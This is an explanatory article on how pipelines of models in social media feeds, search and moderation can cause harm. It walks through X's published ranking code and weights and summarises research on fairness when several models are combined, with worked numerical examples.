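# Harms from several AI models working together in social media, search and content moderation

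## How platforms combine many models

Social media feeds, search engines and content moderation use machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned from past data to predict, label or write something. A large platform uses many at once. One model selects a few thousand posts that a person might care about and another predicts how that person would react to each, while others detect spam, translate, choose advertisements or write summaries. The platform also applies rules written by employees and uses human reviewers for hard cases. A "component" is any part of a product that changes what a user sees or may do, whether it is a model, a rule, a numerical cut-off or a person. A "platform pipeline" is the ordered set of components that a post, query or account passes through before a user sees the result.

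A team that builds a spam classifier will normally test it by itself, counting how much spam it catches and how many innocent posts it flags. This is model-level analysis. System-level analysis examines how the whole pipeline affects users, who experience the classifier's output only after other components have acted on it. The pipeline can cause harm that testing the classifier alone would miss. For example, everyone involved may find the classifier's error rate acceptable, while a later component built by a different team treats every flag as proof of spam.

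### The path of a post on X

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) noted. PPC Land (2026) found that the first 2026 version, released on 20 January, lacked the numerical weights for ranking and also the advertising code that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised. An update on 15 May added content classifiers and advertising code. In the update's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), xAI, the company behind the Grok language models, sets out the algorithm's stages in order. On 13 August X published the weights and the code that governs whether a post is visible at all.

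Take an invented post. A nurse with 600 followers uploads a photograph of a clinic door and a link for booking free flu vaccinations.

Classifiers come first. A service named Grox detects spam, sorts posts into categories and checks them against X's policies. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* reports that Grox also gives each post a quality score, topic categories, a score relating to minors and a score for "slop", slang for careless machine-made content. The May code left out the instructions given to Grox, so outsiders could see that a quality score existed but not what counted as quality.

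The remaining steps run when somebody opens the app. The system fetches that person's recent likes, replies and follows. Aras found a step here that can predict a new user's gender, with a confidence score, and pass the prediction along with the request. The code does not show how the system ultimately uses the prediction.

Candidate retrieval then makes a first cut, using little computation to reduce millions of posts to a few thousand. These come from two sources. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the viewer follows, while Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. Phoenix uses two neural networks. One represents the viewer and their history as a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for each post. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score, and the posts with the highest scores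 go forward. If the nurse's post misses that cut for someone who doesn't follow the nurse, no later component can add it back.

Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. The ranking model predicts how the viewer will react to each remaining post. X's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, and xAI adapted it from Grok-1. The May documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the repository, counts about sixty in the August code.

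### The scoring formula

A separate component turns these predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The system multiplies the predicted probability that the viewer will take each action by a fixed weight, then adds the results. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists the August weights. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20. Blocking the author had a weight of −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, muting −58.8 and reporting −234.

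The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports from other people. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. On average, the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so it would have almost no effect on the order without a large weight.

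An example with three of the August weights and invented probabilities shows how this works. The nurse's post competes with a post written to start an argument, and the viewer follows neither author.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score without the report term | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's post | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| Quarrelsome post | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.190 | 0.073 |

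The quarrelsome post ranks first on likes and replies alone, because people reply to it. The report term subtracts 0.023 from the score of the nurse's post and 0.117 from that of the quarrelsome post, which reverses the order. If the model had estimated the chance of a report on the quarrelsome post at 2 in 10,000 instead of 5, that post would have scored 0.143 and still ranked first. A ranking model can therefore predict likes very well and still get this order wrong because of a tiny error in its estimate for a rare event.

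Another component can undo the result without any change in the ranking model's predictions. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a private reader's account of the early December 2026 release, Mick reports that a Grok-based check now labels posts that seem to fish for replies. X's description of the label reads: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, though he thinks it is. If it is live and the check wrongly labels the nurse's post, the post loses its reply term, its score falls to 0.027, and the quarrelsome post ranks above it again.

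The weights keep changing. According to Mick's record, the weight for "Not interested" fell from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with at least three other values in between, and the weight for a like rose to 0.708. Anyone who tested the feed in August therefore tested a somewhat different product from the one people use now.

### After the score

Several adjustments follow the sum. JOPR found that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, may rise to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which could help the nurse. A last step spreads out similar posts.

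These steps matter more than they seem to because the ranking model scores each candidate without reference to the others. xAI explains that this keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. However, no score can then reflect what else is on the screen. Ten posts about dieting, each harmless on its own, get the same scores whether they appear together or apart, and only the later steps can break up the sequence.

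The system then selects 50 posts to show 35, because the visibility checks come after ranking and will remove some. Each check can let a post through, put it behind a warning or drop it. Strangers' posts face a stricter set of rules than posts from accounts the viewer follows, which skip 26 of the checks by JOPR's count. The stricter set includes a spam classifier that X has tuned for high recall, which means it catches as much spam as possible but produces more false positives (harmless posts or innocent accounts that a classifier marks as breaking the rules). A fair argument for treating the two groups differently is that a false positive on a stranger's post removes one suggestion the viewer never asked for, whereas hiding a followed account's post takes away something they chose.

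The classifier might flag the nurse's post because a free offer with a link resembles spam. One component may already have ranked it higher for strangers because she is little known, and another would now remove it from their feeds. Her followers would still see and like it. Antipov points out that this design would explain why some authors complain that new views suddenly stop while regular readers keep reacting. X has begun testing a tool that lets people download the labels on their accounts and posts from the past month. Social Media Today reported that the test covers a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old.

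The system adds advertisements last, which can change the order of posts again. The default method separates the ranked posts into brand-safe and unsafe ones, then rearranges them so that advertisements appear only beside the safe ones. The system also inserts account suggestions and prompts at fixed positions.

xAI wrote in its documentation that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. As a description of what the ranking model takes in, that may well be right. But the weights, the 25% discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, the author penalty and the two sets of visibility rules are all choices that people made and typed in, and they sit exactly where one model's output meets the next component.

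Published code shows the route a post takes, but not how often the classifiers err, on whose posts, or how many people a given rule affects. The numbers in the code can also mislead. The code that Twitter released in 2023 included a rule that multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, because a score affects reach only through a long series of interactions between users and the feed. The same caution applies to the 25% discount of 2026.

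### Search pages and moderation queues

A search page that opens with a generated answer has its own pipeline. A first model rewrites the query. If someone asks about an antibiotic and then types "can I drink with it", the model turns this into a full question that names the drug. A retrieval step then fetches perhaps a hundred passages from an index by matching keywords, comparing vectors, or both. A slower, more exact model re-ranks them and keeps the best few. A language model writes an answer from those passages, and either that model or a separate step attaches citations. Each step depends on the output of the one before it, so if the rewriting step inserts the wrong drug, the remaining steps can all work as designed and the page will still show a fluent answer, with accurate citations, about a medicine the person is not taking.

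Moderation usually works by staged review: a small classifier screens every post and passes some to a larger model or a person. If people upload ten million posts a day and one in a hundred breaks the rules, a classifier that catches 95% of the bad posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones will produce 95,000 correct flags and 99,000 false positives. Removing everything it flags would therefore remove more acceptable posts than harmful ones. To avoid this, the platform sets thresholds, which are the scores above which a component acts. It removes posts with very high scores at once, sends those in a middle band to the larger model or a reviewer, and leaves the rest up. An author who objects can appeal to another reviewer or model. This appeal stage misses some errors because people appeal only against decisions they know about, and platforms normally notify authors when they remove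 a post but often don't when they rank it lower.

### Four types of component

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich sorted the parts of a typical social media platform into four types. They drew on features from across the industry that they had observed or found in public documents, and the scheme fits X's later code well.

Primary ranking models order the main surfaces, such as the home feed or an "Explore" page. Lum and Lazovich include the retrieval step in this type because the items it lets through greatly affect what people finally see. Peripheral ranking models order everything else, including suggested accounts, search results, trending news and advertisements. Auxiliary models, such as Grox or any toxicity classifier, produce scores, labels or vectors that other components use, but do not rank items themselves. The last type is business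 logic, the rules that employees write by hand. Some of these rules limit repeated authors. JOPR found another in X's code, a filter for the 2026 Brazilian elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law.

Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is "in fact, the entire system", and think it is a mistake to use the term for only the first type, as public argument generally does. Their main reason is that whatever a person sees, through any component, affects whom they follow, which then affects the ranking. An account that the suggestion model promotes will gain followers, and its later success will look like plain popularity.

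The point has become stronger with X's August code. Following an account there adds its posts to the pool, exempts its original posts from the 25% discount, and switches off those 26 visibility checks. A person who accepts a poor suggestion from the "Who to Follow" box therefore also relaxes the safety rules for that account, probably without knowing it. Neither the team that tests the suggestion model nor the team that tests the spam classifier has a particular reason to look for this.

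### One score, several uses

Auxiliary models raise a further difficulty because several components may use the same output for different purposes. Lum and Lazovich describe platforms that use model scores to choose which posts human reviewers should see, to adjust a post's rank, and to prompt an author to reconsider before posting. A toxicity score could also trigger removal or keep an advertisement away from a post, so the meaning of an error depends on how the score is used.

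The harm from a classifier's error depends on how the platform uses the score. When a woman quotes an insult she has received in order to complain about it, a classifier may wrongly score her post as abusive. If the platform uses the score to remove posts, she loses the post and perhaps, after a few such errors, her account. If it ranks the post lower, fewer people read her complaint and she may never learn why. If it only holds back an advertisement, the platform loses a little money, and so does she if she earns a share. If it asks whether she really wants to post, she loses a few seconds and feels some irritation. The harm varies just as much when the classifier misses real abuse. The platform loses a small chance to change the author's mind if the score would have triggered a prompt, but it leaves the abuse in front of its target if the score would have triggered removal.

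This has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a post really is abusive, and suppose the classifier estimates it accurately. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, that is, when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm,

which is the same as *p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

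If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as leaving an abusive one up, the threshold for removal should be 0.9. If an unnecessary prompt is a quarter as bad as a missed chance to prompt, the threshold for prompting should be 0.2. A post that the classifier scores at 0.5 should then get a prompt and stay up. A single accuracy figure can't establish whether the classifier is good enough, because it may be good enough for prompts but not for removal. Its developers can't judge this either if they don't know who uses the score. If they retrain the model in a way that raises its scores slightly, the effect of every threshold set by other teams changes immediately.

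### The harms at issue

Most people who worry about feeds are thinking of exposure to harmful content, such as extremist material, abuse, graphic violence, or a series of posts whose harm adds up. This exposure can happen when a classifier misses a harmful post, when a ranking model promotes a provocative post because it draws replies, or when a rule boosts a post before any check has caught it.

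Wrongful removal is the opposite error. Platforms delete harmless posts, suspend innocent people's accounts or, in a milder form, quietly reduce people's reach, as happened to the nurse. Measures against exposure tend to make wrongful removal worse, since a lower threshold catches more harmless posts along with the harmful ones.

The third harm is unequal treatment, which is judged by comparing groups. Lum and Lazovich point out that any amplification of overtly harmful content is unwanted, but a disparity between groups is bad only relative to some idea of a fair share, and people disagree about what that is. Some accept unequal reach if it follows users' interests, while others want platforms to promote groups that have long gone unheard. Reach affects income as well as influence, because many people now earn part of their living from their audience. A pipeline can produce a disparity that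 no component shows clearly. For example, if a model wrongly flags one group's posts slightly more often than other groups' posts, those posts may rank lower, and the group may lose followers as a result.

A feed can spread a false claim that somebody posted, with the pipeline choosing who sees it. A generated answer can also introduce a falsehood that appears in none of its sources, or use a true sentence to answer the wrong question. In those cases, there is no user post for a moderator to take down.

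## Theory of fairness when models are combined

Two filters can each pass two groups' posts at the same rate and still produce very different results for the groups when combined. Suppose a platform recommends a post to strangers only if it passes a spam filter and then a quality filter. Groups A and B have each written 100 acceptable posts. Each filter, run on all the posts, passes 50 from A and 50 from B, so a team that tests either filter alone finds no disparity. In A, the same 50 posts pass both filters, so 50% of the group's posts reach strangers. In B, passing one filter is unrelated to passing the other, so only half of the 50 posts that pass the first filter also pass the second, and 25% of the group's posts reach strangers.

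The general rule is

share passing both = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that pass each filter, and the covariance measures how strongly passing one goes with passing the other. The covariance is 0.25 in A and zero in B. If the filters had passed opposite halves of B's posts, it would have been −0.25 and nothing from B would have got through. The tests of the separate filters look the same in all of these cases. To see the difference, somebody has to run both filters on the same posts and compare the results by group, which neither team needs to do in order to finish its own work.

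### General results on composition

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the study of systems built from algorithms that are fair in isolation, using two definitions of fairness.

Conditional parity requires that, among people with the same relevant qualifications, each protected group has the same chance of each outcome. For example, equally qualified men and women must, on average, be equally likely to see a job advertisement.

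Individual fairness compares people. For every pair of people *u* and *v*, it requires

|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*),

where *p*ᵤ is the probability that the classifier accepts *u*, and *D*(*u*, *v*) is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how different the two people are for the task in question. If the distance is zero, their chances must be equal. This is the stricter definition, but somebody has to supply the distances, and people disagree about who is similar to whom. Group definitions are popular largely because a company can measure them without settling that argument.

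Suppose two classifiers each satisfy conditional parity and accept person *u* with probabilities *p*ᵤ and *p*′ᵤ. Whether a person needs both acceptances or just one, the combined decision satisfies parity only if the average of *p*ᵤ × *p*′ᵤ is the same in every group. That average can differ between groups even when the separate averages of *p*ᵤ and *p*′ᵤ do not. The two filters above are the extreme case, in which every probability is 0 or 1. The combined decision does satisfy parity if each classifier gives all equally qualified people the same chance, but such a classifier would have to ignore any other information it had about them.

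Individual fairness can also fail. Dwork and Ilvento's main example is two advertisers competing for one advertising slot. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to reach each of them with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods expects the first person to buy more, so it bids for that person with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. But if the seller always outbids the employer, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, half the second person's probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

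Dwork and Ilvento prove that such a pair of fair classifiers exists for any two tasks on which people differ, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between competing bids. The theorem shows that failure is possible but does not show how often it happens. Dwork and Ilvento think it is common, and cite field evidence by Lambrecht and Tucker that advertisements meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because demand for the attention of certain groups was high.

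They also propose a remedy in which the platform first picks an advertiser at random, without looking at the person, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both people in the example see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the first person's probability of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.8 to 0.55, so a platform that adopts this method will leave more slots empty and lose money.

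Repeated decisions on the same question cause a different problem, because they can widen the gap between people's chances. If one college admits a student with probability 0.5 and another student with probability 0.01, the gap is 0.49. If both students apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02, and the gap grows to 0.73. With enough applications the gap closes again, because both chances approach one, but that would take hundreds of applications, and few people apply to so many colleges.

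The same arithmetic applies to moderation when any one of several classifiers can hide a post. Suppose ten classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of one author's harmless posts and 2% of another's, and their errors are independent. The first author then loses 9.6% of their harmless posts and the second loses 18.3%, so the gap grows from one percentage point to almost nine. Dwork and Ilvento found that if everyone already has at least an even chance of a positive result, adding another fair classifier that also gives everyone at least an even chance preserves fairness. This guarantee does not cover wrongful flags, because they are far less likely than that.

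Components can also follow different standards. In another of their examples, ten students with equal grades win admission to a university. Two can pay the fees, five need a quarter of the cost and three need all of it. The financial aid office has limited money, so it gives full packages by lottery, with the same odds for everyone. Each office is fair by its own standard, yet the two students who can pay are certain to be able to attend, while the other eight depend on the lottery. Judging whether the whole system is fair requires deciding which outcome matters, and attendance is a better candidate than admission or aid.

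Tests of single components can also suggest bias when the pipeline as a whole is fair. Suppose an early stage passes one of two equally good posts with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. A later stage that considers the first post only half the time, and otherwise rejects it, would look biased when tested alone, but it makes the posts' overall chances equal. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that an auditor who tests parts without understanding the whole can't safely draw a positive or negative conclusion.

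Measuring the final result for broad groups does not always help either. Suppose the household-goods seller bids especially high for new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and raises its bids for all women. The advertisement then reaches many more women without children, but the seller still outbids the employer for new mothers. Men and women may now see the advertisement at the same rate, even though new mothers hardly see it. The employer may be unable to detect this because the law may forbid it to collect data on parenthood.

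### When later decisions depend on the company

The results so far mostly treat each person's outcome separately, but ranking compares each item with the others that passed the earlier stages. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, studied such cases and found that just two stages can produce unfairness of any size.

In the simplest example, candidates belong to fixed teams, and a company hires one whole team at random, so everyone has the same chance of a job. The company later promotes everyone it hired if they are its favourite team, and nobody otherwise. It treats all members of a team alike, but only candidates on the favourite team ever had a chance of promotion.

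In a more realistic version without a favourite, a company promotes the best performer on each team and always places a minority employee with a more experienced majority colleague. Minority employees will then rarely win promotion, whether the company intended this or wanted to give each of them a mentor. In either case, an audit that checks whether hiring was fair and whether the best performer on each team was promoted would find nothing wrong. On a feed, a retrieval step could disadvantage small authors in the same way by usually fetching their posts alongside very popular ones, even though each post received an accurate score.

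Dwork and colleagues show that the first stage can guard against this if similar people have similar chances of being placed in each kind of group. Its designers need to know which family of rules the later stage may use, but not the exact rule, so the later team keeps some freedom to change its methods. This is less demanding than designing the whole pipeline as one unit, but the two teams still need to talk to each other.

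Fairness carries over more easily in some combinations, such as ensembles, in which several models perform the same task and the system combines their outputs. According to *OxEnsemble* (2025), fairness enforced on each member carries over to the ensemble if, within each relevant group, the ensemble is more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong. The components of a feed mostly perform different tasks, so this result applies more readily to a set of spam classifiers than to a spam classifier followed by a ranking model.

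### When fairness multiplies

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, asked how much fairness at each stage contributes to the final decision. They define a pipeline as an ordered set of decisions in which an unsatisfactory result at any stage ends the process. Their measure adapts "equal opportunity", which requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of selection. A decision satisfies (1 + ε)-equal opportunity if

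(1 + ε) × Pr(selected | qualified, majority) ≤ Pr(selected | qualified, minority).

Here Pr means probability and the vertical bar means "given". With ε = 0, qualified minority candidates must do at least as well as qualified majority candidates. A positive ε gives the minority candidates an advantage, which an employer might choose in order to offset an existing bias.

If the first stage satisfies the condition with ε and the second with δ, the whole pipeline satisfies it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). This follows from the chain rule of probability, because a qualified person's chance of final selection equals the chance of passing the first stage times the chance of passing the second after passing the first. Small disadvantages therefore compound. If qualified minority candidates had 90% of the majority's chance at each of five stages, they would have 59% of the majority's chance overall.

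Bower and colleagues illustrate the rule with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview and equally likely to be hired afterwards, the expected number of minority hires is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they are equally likely to get an interview and three times as likely to be hired afterwards. If a preference at the interview stage is followed by an equal and opposite one at the hiring stage, the expected number is 0.2, the same as in a neutral process.

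The result needs three assumptions. The first is that nobody can be selected at the end without passing the first stage, which is usually true. The second is that the second stage is fair among the people who reach it. The two filters at the start of the section break this assumption, because the second filter passes all 50 of A's survivors but only 25 of B's 50. It looked fair because its team tested it on all the posts instead of only those that the first filter let through. A team can often correct that mistake with little effort.

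The remaining assumption, that the first stage is fair to people who are qualified for the *final* outcome, is harder to meet. Suppose 100 people in each group could do a job well. Eighty in the majority group have a polished CV, but only 40 in the minority group do, because fewer of them had advice on writing one. In each group, the employer interviews half of those with a polished CV and hires half of those it interviews. Each stage treats the groups equally by its own standard, but the employer hires 20 people from the majority group and 10 from the minority group. A feed has the same problem if retrieval selects posts that people are likely to click but the platform's goal is to show posts they find useful.

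Bower and colleagues also warn that a later stage may be unable to correct unfairness in an earlier one. If only one or two minority applicants get interviews, hiring all of them will not make the process fair.

### Multiplied scores in recommenders

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision, but a ranking system combines scores. In *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2021), Wang, Thain and colleagues, all then at Google Brain, studied recommenders that multiply the outputs of several models. In their opening example, a bookseller estimates the chance that a reader will click on a book and the rating the reader would give it after clicking, then multiplies the two to rank the books.

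| Author of book | Click score | Rating score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

When the books are ranked by either score alone, the non-white authors take first and last place and the white authors take the middle two, so each group has one book in the top half. When the books are ranked by the product of the two scores, both white authors come first. If readers see only the top half, the non-white authors go from equal exposure to none. Wang and colleagues show that a group can lose all its exposure this way even when all the scores are almost identical, because exposure depends only on the order.

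The result is also relevant to systems that add scores, because adding the logarithms of two scores ranks items in the same order as multiplying the scores. X's weighted formula belongs to this family, but any particular formula has to be tested separately.

Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which fair components do make a fair system. For exposure, they prove that this holds if each component's log scores are symmetric around the same middle value in both groups, and the sums of those log scores are also symmetric. Their second measure, pairwise accuracy, uses pairs of items from different groups where the user clicked one and ignored the other. The system is fair by this measure if it ranks the clicked item higher equally often, whichever group that item came from. Fair components make a fair system here if, for instance, they always give the higher score to the same item in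 a pair.

They tested these ideas by simulating repairs to components. For each repair, they gave every item in one group the score of the item with the same rank in the other group, which made the two groups' score distributions identical. They could then recalculate the final ranking without retraining anything.

On artificial data with two independent components, repairing both reduced the exposure gap from 0.53 to about 0.04, on a scale where zero is equality and one means that a single group gets all the exposure. Repairing only one left a gap of at least 0.37. The data were then changed so that, in one group only, items that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other. Repairing both components now left a gap of 0.25. With a cruder repair, which only rescaled each group's scores, repairing both components left a larger gap (0.39) than repairing just the second (0.15).

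The results were much better on real data. The researchers built a ranking with four components from a public dataset of German credit records, and repairing all four reduced the gap between men and women from 0.22 to 0.07. Their main test used a large production recommender with one model that predicted clicks and two that predicted satisfaction. At the start, the recommender ranked the clicked item correctly 58.6% of the time if the item came from one group and 74.1% if it came from the other.

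| Component repaired | Gap in simulation (percentage points) | Gap after retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | not reported |
| Click model | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| First satisfaction model | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Second satisfaction model | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| All three | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The simulation figures are for the repair that brought each component's own gap to exactly zero. The retrained models used slightly different data, so the two columns are not strictly comparable, but both support repairing all three models separately. No single repair was enough, but the three together removed most of the gap without the teams having to train the models jointly.

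Wang and colleagues attribute the success to correlation between most of the components' scores. Such correlation is plausible between models that predict clicks and satisfaction, since they learn from much the same behaviour, but less obvious between a ranking model and a spam classifier, which have different jobs and training data. The study covers only the scoring stage of one production system, so it can't establish how often composition fails across the industry. It does show that the worst case is not the norm everywhere, and other companies can use the simulation to check their own systems fairly easily.

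Wang and colleagues add that two components can have opposite biases, so that repairing one makes the whole system worse. Research on language models that answer from retrieved documents has found that retrieval can either reduce or increase bias. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), adding retrieval reduced the political bias of Llama and Qwen models because the retriever was more balanced than they were, but it increased gender bias because the document collection contained more material associated with men.

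### What an item is worth to each group

All the work described so far compares how a system treats the people or items it selects. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from LinkedIn, instead considers how the system treats the users who receive its recommendations. A system can serve one group of users badly, even when its predictions are accurate, if it combines those predictions according to another group's priorities.

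Suppose a job site can show each user one of two vacancies. Vacancy A has a predicted 0.9 chance of a click and 0.1 chance of an application. Vacancy B has a predicted 0.3 chance of a click and 0.5 chance of an application. These predictions are exactly right for everyone. The site adds the two chances with a weight of 1 each, so A scores 1.0, B scores 0.8, and everyone sees A.

Some users are browsing and others urgently need work. For those who need work, the true value of a click is 0.2 and that of an application is 1.8. Vacancy A gives them 0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.36, while B would have given them 0.96. For the browsers the true weights are reversed, so A gives them 1.64 and is their best item. Testing the click model or the application model would show no error for either group, but the users who need work have lost more than 60% of the value they could have had.

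Hsu and colleagues call this value user utility. The utility of the item a user receives is Σ *a*\*ₖ(*g*) × *Y*ₖ, summed over the possible outcomes *k*, here clicking and applying. *Y*ₖ is what actually happens, for instance 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, and *a*\*ₖ(*g*) is the true worth of outcome *k* to group *g*.

A gap between two groups' average utility can then have three parts. The groups may value the same outcomes differently. They may respond differently to the same items, perhaps because one group has less time to complete an application. Or the system may show them different items. Only the first applies to the invented job site, where everyone sees A and is equally likely to click.

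The paper's bound concerns differences in what the groups value. It sets an upper limit on the resulting gap:

Σₖ E[ |*a*\*ₖ(1) − *a*\*ₖ(0)| |*Y*ₖ − *f*ₖ| + |*a*ₖ − *a*\*ₖ(0)| *f*ₖ + |*a*ₖ − *a*\*ₖ(1)| *f*ₖ ]

The two groups are numbered 0 and 1. E is the average over users and the items they receive, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. *f*ₖ is the model's prediction of outcome *k*, and *a*ₖ is the weight the platform gives that prediction. Σₖ is the sum over all outcomes.

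The formula comes from rewriting the difference in value, (*a*\*ₖ(1) − *a*\*ₖ(0)) × *Y*ₖ, as a sum of three pieces:

(*a*\*ₖ(1) − *a*\*ₖ(0))(*Y*ₖ − *f*ₖ) + (*a*\*ₖ(1) − *a*ₖ) *f*ₖ + (*a*ₖ − *a*\*ₖ(0)) *f*ₖ.

The size of the total is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms, which gives the bound. The first term is large when predictions are poor and the groups value the outcome differently. The other two measure how far the platform's weights are from those each group wants.

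The first term is a reason to improve single models. If two groups care about applications to different degrees, predicting applications better reduces the possible gap between the groups, and a team can do this without knowing how the rest of the pipeline works. Better models can shrink the term but usually can't bring it to zero, because when an outcome *Y* is either yes or no, even a perfect probability *f* differs from it. If someone has a 0.9 chance of clicking, the prediction is off by 0.1 when they click and by 0.9 when they don't, which averages 0.18.

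Better predictions do not reduce the other two terms, which are 0.8 each on the job site. If *Y* is the true probability, the first term is zero, the bound is 1.6 and the actual gap is 1.64 − 0.36 = 1.28. If *Y* is a yes-or-no outcome, the first term adds 0.58, which makes the bound looser. A low bound would therefore rule out a large gap, but a high one does not prove that a large gap exists.

No shared set of weights can solve the problem either. If one group wants a weight of 0.2 and the other wants 1.8, the distances from any weight in between to those two values add up to 1.6, so moving it closer to one group's choice moves it equally far from the other's.

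### Retrieval and the choice of weights

Choosing the right weights doesn't help if the right item never reaches the scoring stage. If the job site's retrieval step selects vacancies that people click and returns only A, those who need work get 0.36 however much weight the site gives to applications. Hsu and colleagues prove more generally that retrieval is a bottleneck, because later scoring can deliver no more than the best item in the retrieved set. A fair and accurate ranking model may therefore pass every test on the candidates it receives even when one group's best options are missing from them.

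The same problem affects people who supply items. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of small businesses whose products the first stage wrongly rates as less relevant. It proposes thresholds for that stage with statistical guarantees that hold for a limited sample of data.

There is a reasonable case for making the correction later. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts Dwork and Ilvento's result and concludes that engineers should aim for a fair final output instead of correcting every component. It makes the correction in the reranker, the model that reorders retrieved documents, because imposing a fairness goal on retrieval may exclude useful documents that no later stage can recover. This works only if the retrieved set already contains good material for everyone, since the reranker can't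 promote documents that weren't retrieved. A company therefore needs to check what retrieval leaves out before deciding where to intervene.

Hsu and colleagues chose the weights using Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning systems whose inner workings are too complicated to analyse. It tries some settings, measures the results and fits a statistical model that predicts how untested settings would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the setting that looks most informative or promising, and repeats. The method suits recommenders because small changes in the weights may have no effect until one changes which item ranks first. If the job site's two weights always add up to 2, raising the weight on applications from 1 to 1.19 changes nothing, but at 1.21 everyone sees B.

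In experiments on synthetic and real data, Hsu and colleagues searched for settings that did well on both total utility and equality between groups. Their equality index equals 1 when the groups receive the same utility. The job site shows why the search needs both goals. The averages below assume two groups of equal size.

| Weights for clicks and applications | People who need work | Browsers | Average | Gap |
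|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 for everyone | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 for everyone | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Each group's own weights | 0.96 | 1.64 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

A search that minimised only the gap would select the second row, which leaves the browsers far worse off than the third row does and the people who need work no better off. If the search maximised only the average benefit, it would select the third row if the groups could be treated differently and the first row otherwise. Optimisation can find these options, but somebody still has to decide how much average benefit to give up for a smaller gap.

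The approach also needs information that many platforms lack. The platform has to measure each group's utility separately in every trial, so it must know or guess which group each user belongs to. With many weights and several small groups, it may need a lot of traffic to distinguish a real improvement from chance, and some users will receive worse recommendations during the search. The true weights are even harder to obtain. A job site can count clicks and applications exactly, but it can't tell from those counts how much an application matters to the person who sent it. If the site guesses wrongly, the search will equalise a quantity that users don't care about.

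## Theory of errors passed between models

Platforms may retrain their personalisation models every few hours, and an update that improves one model can make another worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, sums up this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It explains that the weight a model gives each input depends on the other inputs, so changing one can alter the right weights for all the rest. The paper calls this entanglement. Two models are entangled when changing one alters how well the other works.

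Suppose a toxicity classifier scores posts too low, so that 90% of the posts it scores at 0.6 are abusive. A team that removes posts discovers this by trial and sets its threshold at 0.6. The classifier's developers later correct the scores, and 0.6 now means a 60% chance of abuse. Judged on its own, the classifier has improved. But if nobody changes the threshold, the platform will start deleting posts that have a 40% chance of being harmless.

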